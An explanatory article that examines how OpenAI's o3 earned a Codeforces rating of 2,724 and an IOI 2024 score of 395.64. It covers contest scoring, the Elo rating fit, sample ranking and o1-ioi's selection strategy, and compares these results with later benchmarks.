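# OpenAI o3's Codeforces rating and IOI gold score in "Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models"

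## The announcement, the paper and the two contests

OpenAI o3 is a large language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It first became known partly for its results in competitive programming, in which contestants race to write short programs that solve algorithmic problems. On 20 December 2024, in the last of twelve daily launch events, OpenAI showed a chart that put o3 at a rating of 2,727 on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, copied down the figures as they appeared on screen. OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, published in February 2025, gave the rating as 2,724, at the 99.8th percentile of Codeforces competitors. It also reported that o3 scored 395.64 points out of 600, enough for a gold medal, on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a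 yearly contest for school students.

Neither number comes from a contest that o3 entered. OpenAI ran the model on past problems and worked out how it would have placed.

The Codeforces figure drew most of the attention in December. In *o3, Oh My*, the blogger thezvi collected reactions, including a post by Nat McAleese of OpenAI saying that o3 now had a better rating than Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. A commentator called Deedy estimated that a rating of 2,727 ranked about 175th in the world and that the median IOI gold medallist was rated 2,469, but did not show the calculation for either figure. The paper similarly estimates that o3 would rank among the top 200 active participants.

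### How a Codeforces round works

Mike Mirzayanov, who founded Codeforces, set out the default rules. A round lasts two hours and has five problems, though organisers often change both numbers, and all contestants see the problems at the same time. A solution is a single program that must print the right output for every test within time and memory limits.

During the round, the judge runs each program on a small set of tests called the pretests and reports the result immediately. After the round, it takes each contestant's last program that passed the pretests and runs it on the main set of tests, which nobody has seen. A program that fails these tests earns nothing. Contestants who have locked a solution (given up the right to change it) may also read the code of others in the same group of about 40 and propose a test to break it. They gain 100 points if the test breaks the program and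 lose 50 if it doesn't.

A problem that starts at X points loses X/250 points every minute. Each earlier attempt deducts another 50 points, but a solution always earns at least 30% of the starting value. For example, a contestant who solves a 500-point problem after an hour, on the second try, gets 500 − 120 − 50 = 330 points. In rounds longer than two hours, the value falls more slowly, so that a solution in the last minute is still worth about 52% of the starting value, as in a two-hour round.

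This is the scoring for the site's harder rounds, labelled Division 1, Division 2 or both. In the easier rounds, according to a guide by the Codeforces user djm03178, the number of problems solved counts first and time only adds a penalty. OpenAI used Division 1 and combined rounds, so points alone set the rank. Speed matters a good deal under this system. *When Elo Lies* (2026), a study of Codeforces-based ratings for language models, notes that two participants can solve the same number of problems and still rank differently because one was faster or failed less often.

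### What a rating means

Codeforces turns ranks into ratings with a version of the Elo system from chess. If contestant A has rating R_A and contestant B has rating R_B, then

P(A ranks above B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The formula depends only on the difference between the ratings. In *Open Codeforces Rating System*, MikeMirzayanov (2015) says that a 200-point lead gives a chance of about 0.75 of finishing higher, and a 400-point lead about 0.9. The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, which *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* uses. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10 in 11. The "1 +" in the denominator converts the odds to a probability; without it, the formula would give the odds.

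So a contestant rated 2,724 should finish above one rated 2,324 in about 91% of rounds. A rating of 3,856, which has been enough to lead the site, is 1,132 points above o3's, and the same formula gives o3 about a 0.15% chance of finishing above a contestant at that level, or one round in 677. Even that may slightly overstate o3's chance against the very best. A contestant called jiangly had passed 4,000 by 20 January 2025, the second person to do so, as warmingcium (2025) reported in *Congratulations*. Against a rating of 4,000, o3's chance drops to about 0.06%. Probabilities this small are extrapolations, because nobody has observed thousands of rounds between contestants rated 2,724 and 4,000.

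A human's rating builds up over many rounds. Before each round, Codeforces calculates a contestant's expected place by adding up the other contestants' chances of finishing higher, then adding one. Before one 2015 round, the site's star, tourist, had a rating of 3,503 and an expected place of about 1.7, while Petr, at 3,029, had an expected place of about 10.7. After the round, the site takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, finds the rating that corresponds to that expected place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway towards it. For example, a contestant who was expected to come 100th but came 25th has a geometric mean of 50, so their rating moves halfway towards the rating at which they would have been expected to come 50th in that field. The site then applies a small correction to limit rating inflation.

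o3 had no such history. OpenAI instead fitted one rating to the ranks that the model would have taken in twelve simulated rounds.

Codeforces ratings are calculated from contest rankings, so they measure how well a competitor does relative to others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI use among elite programmers, points out that if everyone in the pool improves by the same amount, nobody's rating changes. o3's rating of 2,724, based on rounds from 2023 and 2024, therefore compares it only with the people who entered those rounds.

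Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants. After a round, it assigns each problem a difficulty, from 800 to about 3,500, based on which contestants solved it. The day after the announcement, the Codeforces user raoxj (2024) argued in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that o3's rating of 2,727 should not be read as the ability to solve problems of difficulty 2,700. raoxj took eight recent rounds, found the score of the human whose performance was closest to 2,727 in each, and worked out how many problems a solver that took no time would have to solve to match it. In the rounds for Division 1 alone, such a solver would need to be certain of solving the problems of difficulty 1,600 to 1,700 and have a roughly 70 to 80% chance of solving one of difficulty 2,100 to 2,400. Humans at that level usually reach the problems that match their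 rating late in the round, when those problems have lost much of their point value.

raoxj assumed an instant solver when OpenAI had published almost nothing about its method. That assumption doesn't apply to the paper's rating of 2,724, for which OpenAI gave o3 the typical scores of humans who solved the same problem. But the general warning still holds, because a contestant's rating sums up a whole round, and a problem's difficulty also depends on where the problem appeared in the round and how much time people had left for it.

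### The olympiad

The 2024 IOI took place in Alexandria, Egypt, over two competition days with three problems each. The IOI's archive lists Nile, Message and Tree on the first day, and Hieroglyphs, Mosaic and Sphinx's Riddle on the second. Each problem is worth 100 points. Contestants have five hours a day, and unlike on Codeforces, their points do not fall with time.

Each problem is divided into subtasks, which are versions of the problem with their own constraints and point values. An early subtask might limit the input to a few hundred numbers, so that a slow method passes, while the last one requires an efficient algorithm. IOI 2026's *contest rules* and IOI 2025's *Contest Rules* use the same scoring scheme. Within one submission, the score for a subtask is the lowest score on any of its test cases, so failing a single test case can lose all the subtask's points. Across submissions,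 the contestant keeps the best score for each subtask, and the sum of those is the score for the problem. For example, if a problem has subtasks worth 30 and 70 points, a program that solves only the first and another that solves only the second together earn the full 100, although neither is a complete solution. Some subtasks also award partial credit, which is why a score like 395.64 has decimals.

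A failed submission carries no penalty, but each problem has a cap of 50 submissions. That is generous for a human, but it constrains a model that can write thousands of programs in the same time, because there has to be a way to select which 50 to submit.

IOI's statistics for 2024 list 362 contestants. The 34 who scored at least 359.71 won gold; silver began at 289.31 and bronze at 216.97. o3's score of 395.64 is about 36 points above the gold threshold. *When the Scaffold Stays On* distinguishes points, which measure performance on a fixed set of problems, from medals, whose thresholds depend on how well that year's contestants did.

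### From AlphaCode to o3

Before 2024, the best-known systems for such contests relied on generating many candidate programs. DeepMind's AlphaCode, from 2022, generated up to a million for a single problem. It first discarded every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them. It then ran the rest on extra inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted one program from each of the largest groups, at most ten in total. AlphaCode performed about as well as the median contestant. AlphaCode 2, which DeepMind built on its Gemini model in 2023, used the same basic method and reached an estimated 85th percentile. It also used a trained model to score the candidates within each group, but people had designed the sequence of generating, filtering, grouping and submitting.

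Such a procedure is a test-time strategy, a way of generating, checking and choosing solutions after training is over. The computation it uses is called test-time compute. AlphaCode used it to make more attempts, while reasoning models use it to think longer about each one. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task many times and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. Programming suits RL well because a computer can run each program and check whether it passes the tests.

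Three of OpenAI's reasoning models matter for the argument:

- **o1** was OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained by RL to work through a long chain of thought before answering. An early version, o1-preview, came out in September 2024.
- **o1-ioi** is o1 with further RL on coding problems and a test-time strategy that OpenAI's researchers wrote for the 2024 olympiad. It took part in that olympiad live, under the contestants' conditions.
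- **o3** is the successor to o1, and McAleese's launch post attributes its strength to "further scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1". The paper tests an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, and not the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025.

For comparison the paper also rates GPT-4o, a general model from May 2024 that answers without a long chain of thought. The livestream and the paper do not agree on every model:

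| Model | Livestream, December 2024 | Paper, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not shown | 808 |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 1,258 |
| o1 | 1,891 | 1,673 |
| o3 | 2,727 | 2,724 |

The livestream and the paper differ by only three points on o3's rating but by 218 on o1's, and OpenAI did not explain why. The livestream's higher figure for o1 may come from a run with more test-time compute, though this is a guess. o3's lead over o1 is 836 points on the livestream's figures and 1,051 on the paper's. Even with the smaller lead, o3 would finish above o1 in more than 99% of rounds.

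"Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models" argues from results like these that scaling up general-purpose reinforcement learning, rather than building techniques for one domain, is a robust path to the best AI performance in fields that require reasoning, such as competitive programming.

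## What the rating of 2,724 measures

In an appendix to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI explains how it calculated the rating of 2,724 and lists how many correct programs o3 wrote for each test problem. Readers can use that list to work out how much of the result depends on the model and how much on the procedure around it.

### The simulated contests

OpenAI used 12 Codeforces rounds held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024, all after o3's training data cut-off. Four were for Division 1 only, and the other eight were open to both divisions. OpenAI also ran an embedding search, which compares texts by meaning and can catch reworded copies, and concluded that the model had not seen the test problems. During training, OpenAI tracked o3's progress on a separate set of mostly Division 2 problems, and it built the 12-round test set only once results on the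 first set were very strong. This makes it less likely that OpenAI chose a version of the model because it happened to do well on the test.

The procedure had six steps:

1. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 separate programs, called samples. It could run code while it worked, for instance to try a program on the examples in the problem statement.
2. A learned scoring function, which is a trained model that predicts how likely a program is to be correct, ranked the samples.
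3. OpenAI submitted up to ten of the samples, and o3 solved the problem if any of them passed the complete set of tests.
4. For each problem it solved, o3 received the median score of the humans who had solved it in the real round with the same number of failed attempts.
5. The total gave o3 a rank among the people who had entered that round.
6. OpenAI then looked for the single rating that best explained all 12 ranks.

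The limit of ten submissions comes from AlphaCode. It is slightly more generous than the rules for humans, because o3 could try again after failing the full tests. OpenAI says that the pretests in Division 1 rounds usually catch the same errors as the full tests. The list of problems supports the view that the extra chances mattered little, since o3 needed more than one submission on only 11 of the problems it solved.

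The last step is a maximum-likelihood fit. Let p_i(R) be the chance, under the Elo formula, that a contestant rated R finishes above human i, and let y_i be 1 if o3 finished above that human and 0 if it didn't. OpenAI does not write out the likelihood, but the usual version chooses R to maximise the average of

y_i log p_i(R) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i(R))

OpenAI averages so that a crowded round counts no more than a small one. The maximum is at the point where the average of p_i equals the average of y_i. In other words, the fitted rating is the one at which a contestant would expect to beat the same share of the field as o3 did. (The appendix prints the Elo formula without the "1 +" in the denominator. This is presumably a misprint, since OpenAI checked that its method recovers the known ratings of human contestants.)

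OpenAI gives no margin of error for the rating. A fit to 12 ranks can't be precise to a few points, so the difference between 2,724 and the announced 2,727 isn't meaningful.

OpenAI also left out one round because it contained an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade. In an interactive problem, the program exchanges messages with the judge instead of reading a fixed input. Leaving this round out may have helped o3. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *LiveCodeBench Pro* that o4-mini-high, a smaller OpenAI model released alongside o3 and set to think for longer, had a rating of about 1,500 on interactive problems and 2,116 overall. But one round out of 13 probably would not have changed o3's average much.

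### What the ranking adds

The value of the scoring function is clearest on problems that o3 rarely got right. Problem D of round 1975, with a difficulty of 1,700, is one of them: only 9 of the 1,162 samples were correct. If c of n samples are correct, the chance that ten random picks include at least one correct program is

1 − C(n − c, 10) / C(n, 10)

where C(n, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten items from n. Here this comes to about 7.5%. With the ranking, o3 solved the problem on its fourth submission.

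OpenAI's paper gives these counts for each problem but no totals, so the totals below are sums of its rows. The two columns for random samples show how many problems one such sample would solve on average.

| Problem difficulty | Problems | One random sample | Ten random samples | First ranked submission | Ten ranked submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 43 | 33.0 | 38.6 | 37 | 40 |
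| 2,001 to 3,000 | 37 | 12.3 | 21.4 | 24 | 30 |
| Above 3,000 | 22 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 102 | 45.6 | 61.8 | 62 | 73 |

o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, about 11 more than ten random picks would have solved. The scoring function was good enough that its first choice alone did as well as ten random ones. More than half of the gain comes from seven problems on which fewer than 2% of the samples were correct. Ten random picks would have solved, on average, 0.6 of these seven. The ranked picks solved all of them, four at the first attempt. On problem E of round 1916, o3 had written just six correct programs, and the scoring function put one of them at the top.

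Ranking can only select a correct program if o3 has generated one. For 23 of the 29 problems that o3 failed to solve, none of its samples was correct. With a perfect ranking, o3 would therefore have solved 79 problems, six more than it did.

The 2,724 rating is for a system that writes 1,162 programs for each problem and uses a second model to choose among them. o3 does worse when it writes only one program per problem, solving around 46 of the 102 problems in the test. OpenAI did not publish a rating for that setup.

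The list also shows that o3's strengths don't follow human difficulty very closely. It produced 143 correct samples on a problem rated 3,400 (round 2002, problem G), but only one on a problem rated 2,000 (round 1943, problem B), and the ranking did not select that one. The other two failures in the easiest group are probably weaker evidence of this, because their official difficulties of 1,900 and 2,000 look wrong. Each was the last problem of its round and came straight after one rated 3,500.

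OpenAI compared o3 with people who had entered at least 8 of the 12 rounds. The best of them solved more than 85% of the problems in the rounds they entered, against about 72% for o3. They did this within each round's time limit and without choosing from a thousand drafts.

### Does the rating reward speed?

raoxj's calculation with an instant solver remains the most careful objection to reading 2,727 as a measure of skill. From it raoxj concluded that the reasoning skill behind the rating was closer to that of a contestant rated 2,200 to 2,300. The conclusion did not depend on perfect accuracy. When raoxj assumed one failed attempt on every problem, the solver still needed to get equally far in each round, only more reliably. In Codeforces Round 990, for example, the required chance of solving the third problem rose from 83% to 93%.

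In the discussion below the post, raoxj compared the situation to matches between humans and AI in video games such as StarCraft 2, where organisers cap the AI's actions per minute. A similar handicap for Codeforces would give the model a few minutes instead of two or three hours, then scale its submission times to the length of the round.

OpenAI's use of the median human score is a handicap of this kind, and it may be too strict on the easy problems. In a round for both divisions, many people solve the first problem, and the median solver is much slower than someone rated 2,700. o3 therefore gets fewer points for that problem than a human with that rating would. OpenAI says that o3's real thinking times would have given it a higher rating, given enough hardware to generate all the samples at once, but it published neither the times nor the higher rating.

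The results on individual problems also count against an estimate of 2,200 to 2,300. With its ten ranked submissions, o3 solved 8 of the 11 problems with a difficulty between 2,700 and 2,900, so it wasn't relying on quick solutions to easy problems. By definition, a human with the same rating as a problem has an even chance of solving it.

But the median rule corrects only for the points humans lose by solving problems late, not for the problems they have no time to attempt. o3 worked on all the problems in parallel, and OpenAI gave it a typical human score for each, so its total could be higher than most humans have time to reach. A commenter on raoxj's post suggested that an average master-level contestant (2,100 or above) might well perform at 2,700 with a week for the round. As a second check, OpenAI reports that predicting people's ratings from the share of problems they solve gives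 similar values to its main method. This check doesn't use submission times, but it has the same gap, because the share of problems humans solve depends on how much time they have.

With enough computing power, o3 could probably solve most problems at the level its rating suggests. The simulation can't show whether a human with that rating and unlimited time would solve more of them.

### Other ratings for the same models

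The ratings of OpenAI's models depend on how they are used, which probably explains why o1 has a rating of 1,891 in the announcement but 1,673 in the paper. Codeforces users quickly pointed out that OpenAI had already published the lower figure in September 2024. Some guessed that the announcement's chart showed o1 pro mode, a setting in which the model uses more computation. This seems more plausible than another guess, that the chart showed o1-ioi, because none of that system's three published ratings (1,807, 2,092 and 2,214) matches.

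When it released o3 on 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the model set a new best result on Codeforces, with all models run at high reasoning effort. A chart that OpenAI later published for gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights, lists ratings of 2,706 for o3 and 2,719 for the smaller o4-mini, both with tools. The most important tool here is a terminal, in which the model can run its programs before submitting them. The released o3 scored 18 points below the early checkpoint's 2,724, a difference too small to mean anything. OpenAI didn't explain in its release post whether the newer ratings also involved writing many samples and ranking them.

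The most prominent challenge to these numbers came in June 2025 from Zheng and colleagues, who included medallists from programming olympiads. Their benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, had 584 problems from Codeforces, the IOI and the ICPC, a contest for university teams. They collected each problem while its contest was running, before any solutions or discussion appeared online. They classed problems with difficulty ratings up to 2,000 as easy, those up to 3,000 as medium and those above 3,000 as hard. The models got one attempt at each problem and no tools.

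Under these conditions o4-mini-high came first with a rating of 2,116, solving 83% of the easy problems and 53% of the medium ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 1,992, and o3-mini with 1,777. No model solved any of the hard problems. The group did not test o3.

The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by humans of a similar rating. The model made 34 more errors than the humans in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. Its programs failed the examples in the problem statement in 45 more cases than the humans' did, and a model with a terminal could have caught those failures. Models did best on problems that need known techniques or step-by-step derivation, and worst on those that depend on spotting one unexpected fact. Zheng and colleagues concluded that high performance came largely from precise implementation and tools,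 not from better reasoning.

Their own data only partly support this. They tried to explain the 603-point gap between their rating of 2,116 for o4-mini-high and OpenAI's 2,719. With ten attempts per problem instead of one, o4-mini at medium effort rose from 1,793 to 2,334. They attributed most of the remaining gap of almost 400 points to tools. But OpenAI's figure was for high effort, which scored 323 points above medium effort on a single attempt. The group could afford only three attempts per problem at high effort, because each full pass cost about $200. Effort may therefore explain a good part of the gap they attributed to tools. OpenAI's chart for gpt-oss allows a more direct estimate, because it rates two models with and without tools. Tools added 159 points to the larger model's rating and 286 to the smaller one's.

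The remaining differences come from how each group ran its test. OpenAI's chart gives o3-mini 2,073 without tools, almost 300 points more than its rating on LiveCodeBench Pro. A single random sample from the early o3 checkpoint was correct about 77% of the time on problems in the easy range, 33% in the medium range and 1% in the hard range. Only the 1% is better than o4-mini-high's result on LiveCodeBench Pro, even though o3 could run its code. The two tests used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models of similar strength could get ratings as far apart as 2,116 and 2,724 if one had a single attempt and the other had ten submissions chosen from more than a thousand samples.

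The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page lists LiveCodeBench Pro ratings of 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2,393 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page listed a Codeforces rating of 3,455 without tools for its Deep Think system, which uses more computation on each answer. According to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the system had one attempt at each of 222 problems from April to October 2025, all with a difficulty above 1,500.

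o3's rating of 2,724 and Deep Think's 3,455 aren't directly comparable, because the problems, the number of attempts and probably the rating calculation differ. But Deep Think reached its rating with one attempt and no tools, the conditions under which every model had failed on hard problems in 2025. A rating of 3,455 implies about a 93% chance of solving a problem with a difficulty of 3,000 and a 50% chance of solving one with a difficulty of 3,455, so no system could reach it while failing every problem above 3,000.

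### Live contests

Outsiders also have to trust the company that ran the simulation. In December 2024 the Codeforces user di_z complained that nobody knew which problems o3 had solved, or whether they were old ones, and proposed that OpenAI enter its models in live rounds. An engineer would paste in the problem statements, submit the model's code and publish a screen recording afterwards. Codeforces would create special accounts for AI systems and exclude them from human rating calculations. di_z hoped this would create the kind of excitement that surrounded the public matches of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in 2016 and 2017.

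The paper answered di_z's first question with its list of problems. OpenAI's live tests came later, on the Japanese platform AtCoder, which invites top contestants to its World Tour Finals. The finals have an algorithm division, where problems have exact answers, as on Codeforces, and a heuristic division, where contestants compete to find the best solution to an optimisation problem that is too hard to solve perfectly. OpenAI's entry came second in the heuristic division in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI came first in both divisions and solved all five problems in the algorithm division. These entries were later systems than the o3 checkpoint in the paper, so their places are evidence of how quickly OpenAI's models improved but can't confirm the rating of 2,724.

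## What was and was not hand-written in the IOI result

OpenAI's o1-ioi competed live in the 2024 IOI, with the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. It scored 213 points, about four short of a bronze medal. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64 points. OpenAI says o3 did this without the hand-crafted strategies that o1-ioi had needed.

### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

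For o1-ioi's extra RL training, OpenAI used difficult programming problems. The test-time strategy that its researchers wrote had six steps:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks and gave the model one prompt per subtask, with the text about the other subtasks removed.
2. o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. OpenAI's paper gives this number per subtask where it describes the method, but per problem where it describes the live contest.
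3. The model wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and validators, which are programs that check whether an input obeys the subtask's constraints. The system kept 256 inputs, each accepted by at least 75% of the validators.
4. As AlphaCode did, the system grouped programs with identical outputs on these inputs into clusters.
5. It ranked the clusters. Programs lost points for failing the examples in the problem statement or making errors on the generated inputs, and a learned scoring function added its own estimate of their quality. The researchers tuned the weights on problems from earlier IOIs.
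6. It submitted one program for each subtask in turn, starting from the hardest, and skipped subtasks that it had already solved.

Clustering saves submissions. If 3,000 programs behave identically on 256 inputs, they are probably all correct or all wrong, so submitting a few of them is enough. Starting with the last and hardest subtask can also save submissions, because it is usually the full problem, and a program that solves it will often solve the easier versions.

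The strategy shows that the researchers knew these contests well. Saengja, who won an IOI bronze medal in 2013 and has coached contestants since, notes in *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming* that human contestants commonly work on each subtask separately.

### What the strategy added

On Codeforces, the extra training raised the rating from o1's 1,673 to 1,807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2,092, and using the full strategy raised it to 2,214. The strategy therefore added about three times as many points as the training (407 versus 134), and most of the strategy's gain came from a simple filter that AlphaCode had already used.

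Choosing the 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 points on average at the IOI, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The strategy therefore added 57 points.

OpenAI didn't publish the effect of each step at the IOI, but a later NVIDIA project gives some idea. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) built a similar system around gpt-oss-120b, with generated tests and the 75% rule, and ran it on the IOI 2025 problems. With 5,000 programs per subtask and 50 submissions per problem, random selection scored 300.10. Clustering the programs and submitting from the largest clusters first did no better, at 299.87. The score rose to 446.75 when the model compared programs from different clusters in pairs and the system ranked the clusters by their wins. o1-ioi had no such tournament, but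 the result suggests that clustering helps only with a good way to rank the clusters.

Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) tried a simpler version on the 2024 problems, with only 50 programs per subtask, also starting with the hardest subtask. With this method, o1 came very close to a bronze medal, as o1-ioi had. The versions of o1 may have differed, so this only hints that o1-ioi's extra training and thousands of extra programs gained little under the submission limit.

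### Why more submissions led to gold

With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi scored 362.14, enough for gold by 2.43 points. It needed no selection strategy for this.

The IOI counts the best score on each subtask, so an extra submission can raise the total but never lower it. Suppose 10 of 10,000 programs solve a certain subtask. Fifty programs picked at random would include at least one of those 10 only about 5% of the time. Without the submission limit, all 10,000 could be submitted, and the official judge would find the ones that work by running them on the hidden tests.

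In a post on Codeforces, OpenAI published the programs behind the 362.14 points. There are only ten:

| Problem | First program | Second program | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nile | 100 | none | 100 |
| Message | 79.64 | none | 79.64 |
| Tree | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Hieroglyphs | 34 | 10 | 44 |
| Mosaic | 22 | 20 | 37 |
| Sphinx's Riddle | 50 | 43 | 71.5 |
| All | 302.64 | | 362.14 |

On Sphinx's Riddle, the first program earned half the points on every subtask. The second earned full points on the first three subtasks, which are worth 43 together. The combined score is 43 plus half of the remaining 57, or 71.5. On Mosaic, both programs solved the first subtask, and its five points count only once. (The appendix of the paper gives 42 for Mosaic, which counts them twice. Only 37 fits the total of 362.14.)

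The first six programs alone would have earned a silver medal, and the other four raised the result to gold. Since the rules allow 300 submissions over the six problems, o1-ioi could have won gold within the limit if its strategy had picked these ten programs. Its main weakness under contest rules was therefore in choosing which programs to submit. Saengja makes a similar point, that the model "knows" these solutions but that they lie so deep that it takes 10,000 attempts to find them.

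Human contestants very rarely reach the submission limit, according to a member of the host's scientific committee quoted in IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2024). On the first day, 370 contestants made just over 8,000 submissions, or about 22 each across three problems. The relaxed rule allowed o1-ioi 30,000 submissions for the same problems, more than three times the contestants' combined total.

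With so many attempts, a wrong program might also pass by luck. One commenter on OpenAI's post suspected this of the program for Message because its basic idea looked unsound, but later found that the program was correct. Another pointed out that 44 points on Hieroglyphs would have been the fourth-best score among the contestants in Alexandria.

### What o3 did instead

For o3, OpenAI dropped nearly all of this hand-written strategy, including the separate prompts for subtasks, the clusters and the weights tuned on past olympiads. The model got one prompt per problem, with the original text and all the subtasks, and wrote 1,024 samples. OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute, probably those with the longest reasoning.

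o3's score of 395.64 is 182.64 points above o1-ioi's live result. It is also 33.5 points above what o1-ioi managed with 10,000 submissions per problem, so better selection alone could not have closed the gap, at least with the programs that o1-ioi had written.

o3 still benefited from the scoring rule, because its 50 programs could earn points on different subtasks. OpenAI published neither o3's programs nor its score on each problem, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 395.64 came from complete solutions and how much from combining partial ones.

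### Checking a fast program against a slow one

OpenAI argues that o3 did not need the strategy because it had learned to do some of the same work while reasoning. In Figure 6 of the paper, for example, o3 writes a second, much simpler program and uses it to check the first.

Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in a list. A slow program that tries every run is easy to get right, but a list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion runs, too many for the time limit. A fast program reads the list once and keeps track of the best sum so far. A common mistake is to start that best sum at zero. With that mistake, the fast program still prints the right answer for the list 4, −6, 5, where both programs print 5. But for −3, −1, −2, the slow program correctly prints −1 and the fast one prints 0. Comparing the outputs reveals the bug before the fast program is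 submitted.

Competitive programmers call this stress testing and usually run it on thousands of small random inputs. When OpenAI posted o1-ioi's programs in September 2024, a Codeforces user asked whether the model tested its solutions this way. Someone apparently from OpenAI's team replied that it would be "super cool" if AI could one day do so without human heuristics on top. Five months later, the paper reported that o3 tested its solutions this way without those heuristics.

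This check gives better evidence than o1-ioi's clustering, which shows only which programs agree. On a hard problem, the programs in the largest cluster may all share the same mistake, while a brute-force program's answer is very likely correct.

It can't catch everything, though. If the model has misread the problem, both programs may be wrong in the same way, and agreement on small inputs doesn't show that the fast program is fast enough on large ones. Easy tests can prove little. Hugging Face took seven programs by the model DeepSeek-R1 that had passed all the tests in a public dataset, where most tests were short, and all seven failed when submitted to Codeforces.

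OpenAI describes the check as a strategy that o3 discovered for itself. Stress testing is often discussed on programming sites, so the idea was probably in o3's training data, and RL then rewarded o3 for using it at the right moment. The check still supports the paper's argument, because nobody at OpenAI had to write it into the procedure. But OpenAI doesn't report how often o3 ran such checks or how many points they were worth.

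### Is "hand-crafted" the right distinction?

The abstract's claim that o3 reached gold "without hand-crafted domain-specific strategies" is fair. People chose to draw 1,024 samples and submit the 50 with the most reasoning, but neither choice requires any knowledge of programming. The same procedure would work for chemistry questions if the examiner accepted 50 answers. o1-ioi's strategy would not, because it depends on subtasks, input constraints and comparing program outputs.

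People chose the rule of submitting the samples with the most reasoning. That rule is a heuristic, so the claim that o3 did not rely on "hand-crafted inference heuristics" goes too far.

The benefit of this heuristic is unknown because OpenAI reported a score for 50 random samples from o1-ioi but not from o3. For subtasks that o3 solved fairly often, the choice of samples can't have mattered much. If 5% of the 1,024 samples solve a subtask, 50 random picks include at least one correct sample about 93% of the time. If only 1% do, the chance falls to about 40%, and a good selection rule could add many points.

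It isn't clear that preferring long reasoning is a good rule. Samadi and colleagues tested it with gpt-oss-120b, and submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277.36, about 23 points less than random selection. But length did help when they used it to choose which program would represent each cluster in the tournament, scoring 446.75 against 406.49 with random representatives. They warn that a long chain of thought can also signal confusion. o3 may behave differently, because these tests used another model, another year's problems and a separate prompt for each subtask, but the results make it risky to assume that the rule explains o3's score.

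OpenAI could have measured how much the selection rule added by scoring random selections from the samples it already had. If the rule added little, nearly all of the 395.64 points came from the quality of o3's samples, and OpenAI's case for general training is stronger than its paper shows. A large effect would mean that part of the score still depended on a human choice, though a much simpler one than o1-ioi's strategy.

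### The conditions of the score

o1-ioi competed during the olympiad, through a portal that a member of the IOI's technical committee hosted. o3 did not, so it won no medal, but OpenAI kept to the same limit of 50 submissions per problem, and in that respect o3's score is comparable with o1-ioi's 213.

OpenAI used a later checkpoint of o3, with more recent training data, for the IOI than for Codeforces. The IOI score of 395.64 and the Codeforces rating of 2,724 therefore belong to different versions of the model. OpenAI doesn't report a Codeforces rating for the later checkpoint or an IOI score for the earlier one.

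Because o3 was trained on newer data, it might have already seen the problems. OpenAI says the training data ended before the contest and that a search of the data did not find the problems. Neither check rules out similar, older problems in the data, and the minutes show that delegations worried their contestants might have seen such problems too. Poland pointed out a strong similarity between Hieroglyphs and a problem from its national olympiad seven years earlier. Italy and Japan objected that Mosaic was very similar to a four-year-old problem on AtCoder, and the assembly accepted Mosaic by 43 votes to 32, with 32 abstentions.

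o1-ioi scored just 37 and 44 points on these two problems, even with 10,000 submissions for each, so the older versions can't have helped it much. Without o3's scores by problem, nobody can make the same check for o3.

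## Does general training beat specialised pipelines?

From the results of o1-ioi and o3, OpenAI concludes that scaling up general-purpose RL is a better path than building techniques for one domain. The argument has four premises:

- o1-ioi is a fair example of a specialised pipeline.
- o3 did better than o1-ioi.
- o3 did better because OpenAI had scaled up general RL.
- The same will happen in other fields that require reasoning.

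The case for general training is strong. OpenAI had good reason to make o1-ioi as capable as possible, because it was entering the model in a live olympiad. Extra training and a hand-written strategy together raised its Codeforces rating 541 points above o1's. A few months later, o3 scored another 510 points higher. It also nearly doubled o1-ioi's IOI score, with one prompt per problem and about a tenth as many programs. If the next general model can overtake specialised work so quickly, researchers should spend their time on the general model, which also gets better at other things.

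### A later model or a better method

These results show that a later general model can beat an earlier specialised one, but o1-ioi's gains show that specialisation can still improve a given model. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also concludes from those gains that coding-specific RL and selection heuristics can "significantly boost" results.

For o3, OpenAI makes a stronger claim: the techniques that o3 learned in training "eliminated the need" for o1-ioi's clustering and selection. The direct test would be to run o3 with o1-ioi's strategy, but OpenAI reports no such run. The IOI 2024 scores with 50 submissions per problem therefore leave a gap:

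| Model | Simple selection | o1-ioi's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 156 | 213 |
| o3 | 395.64 | no result |

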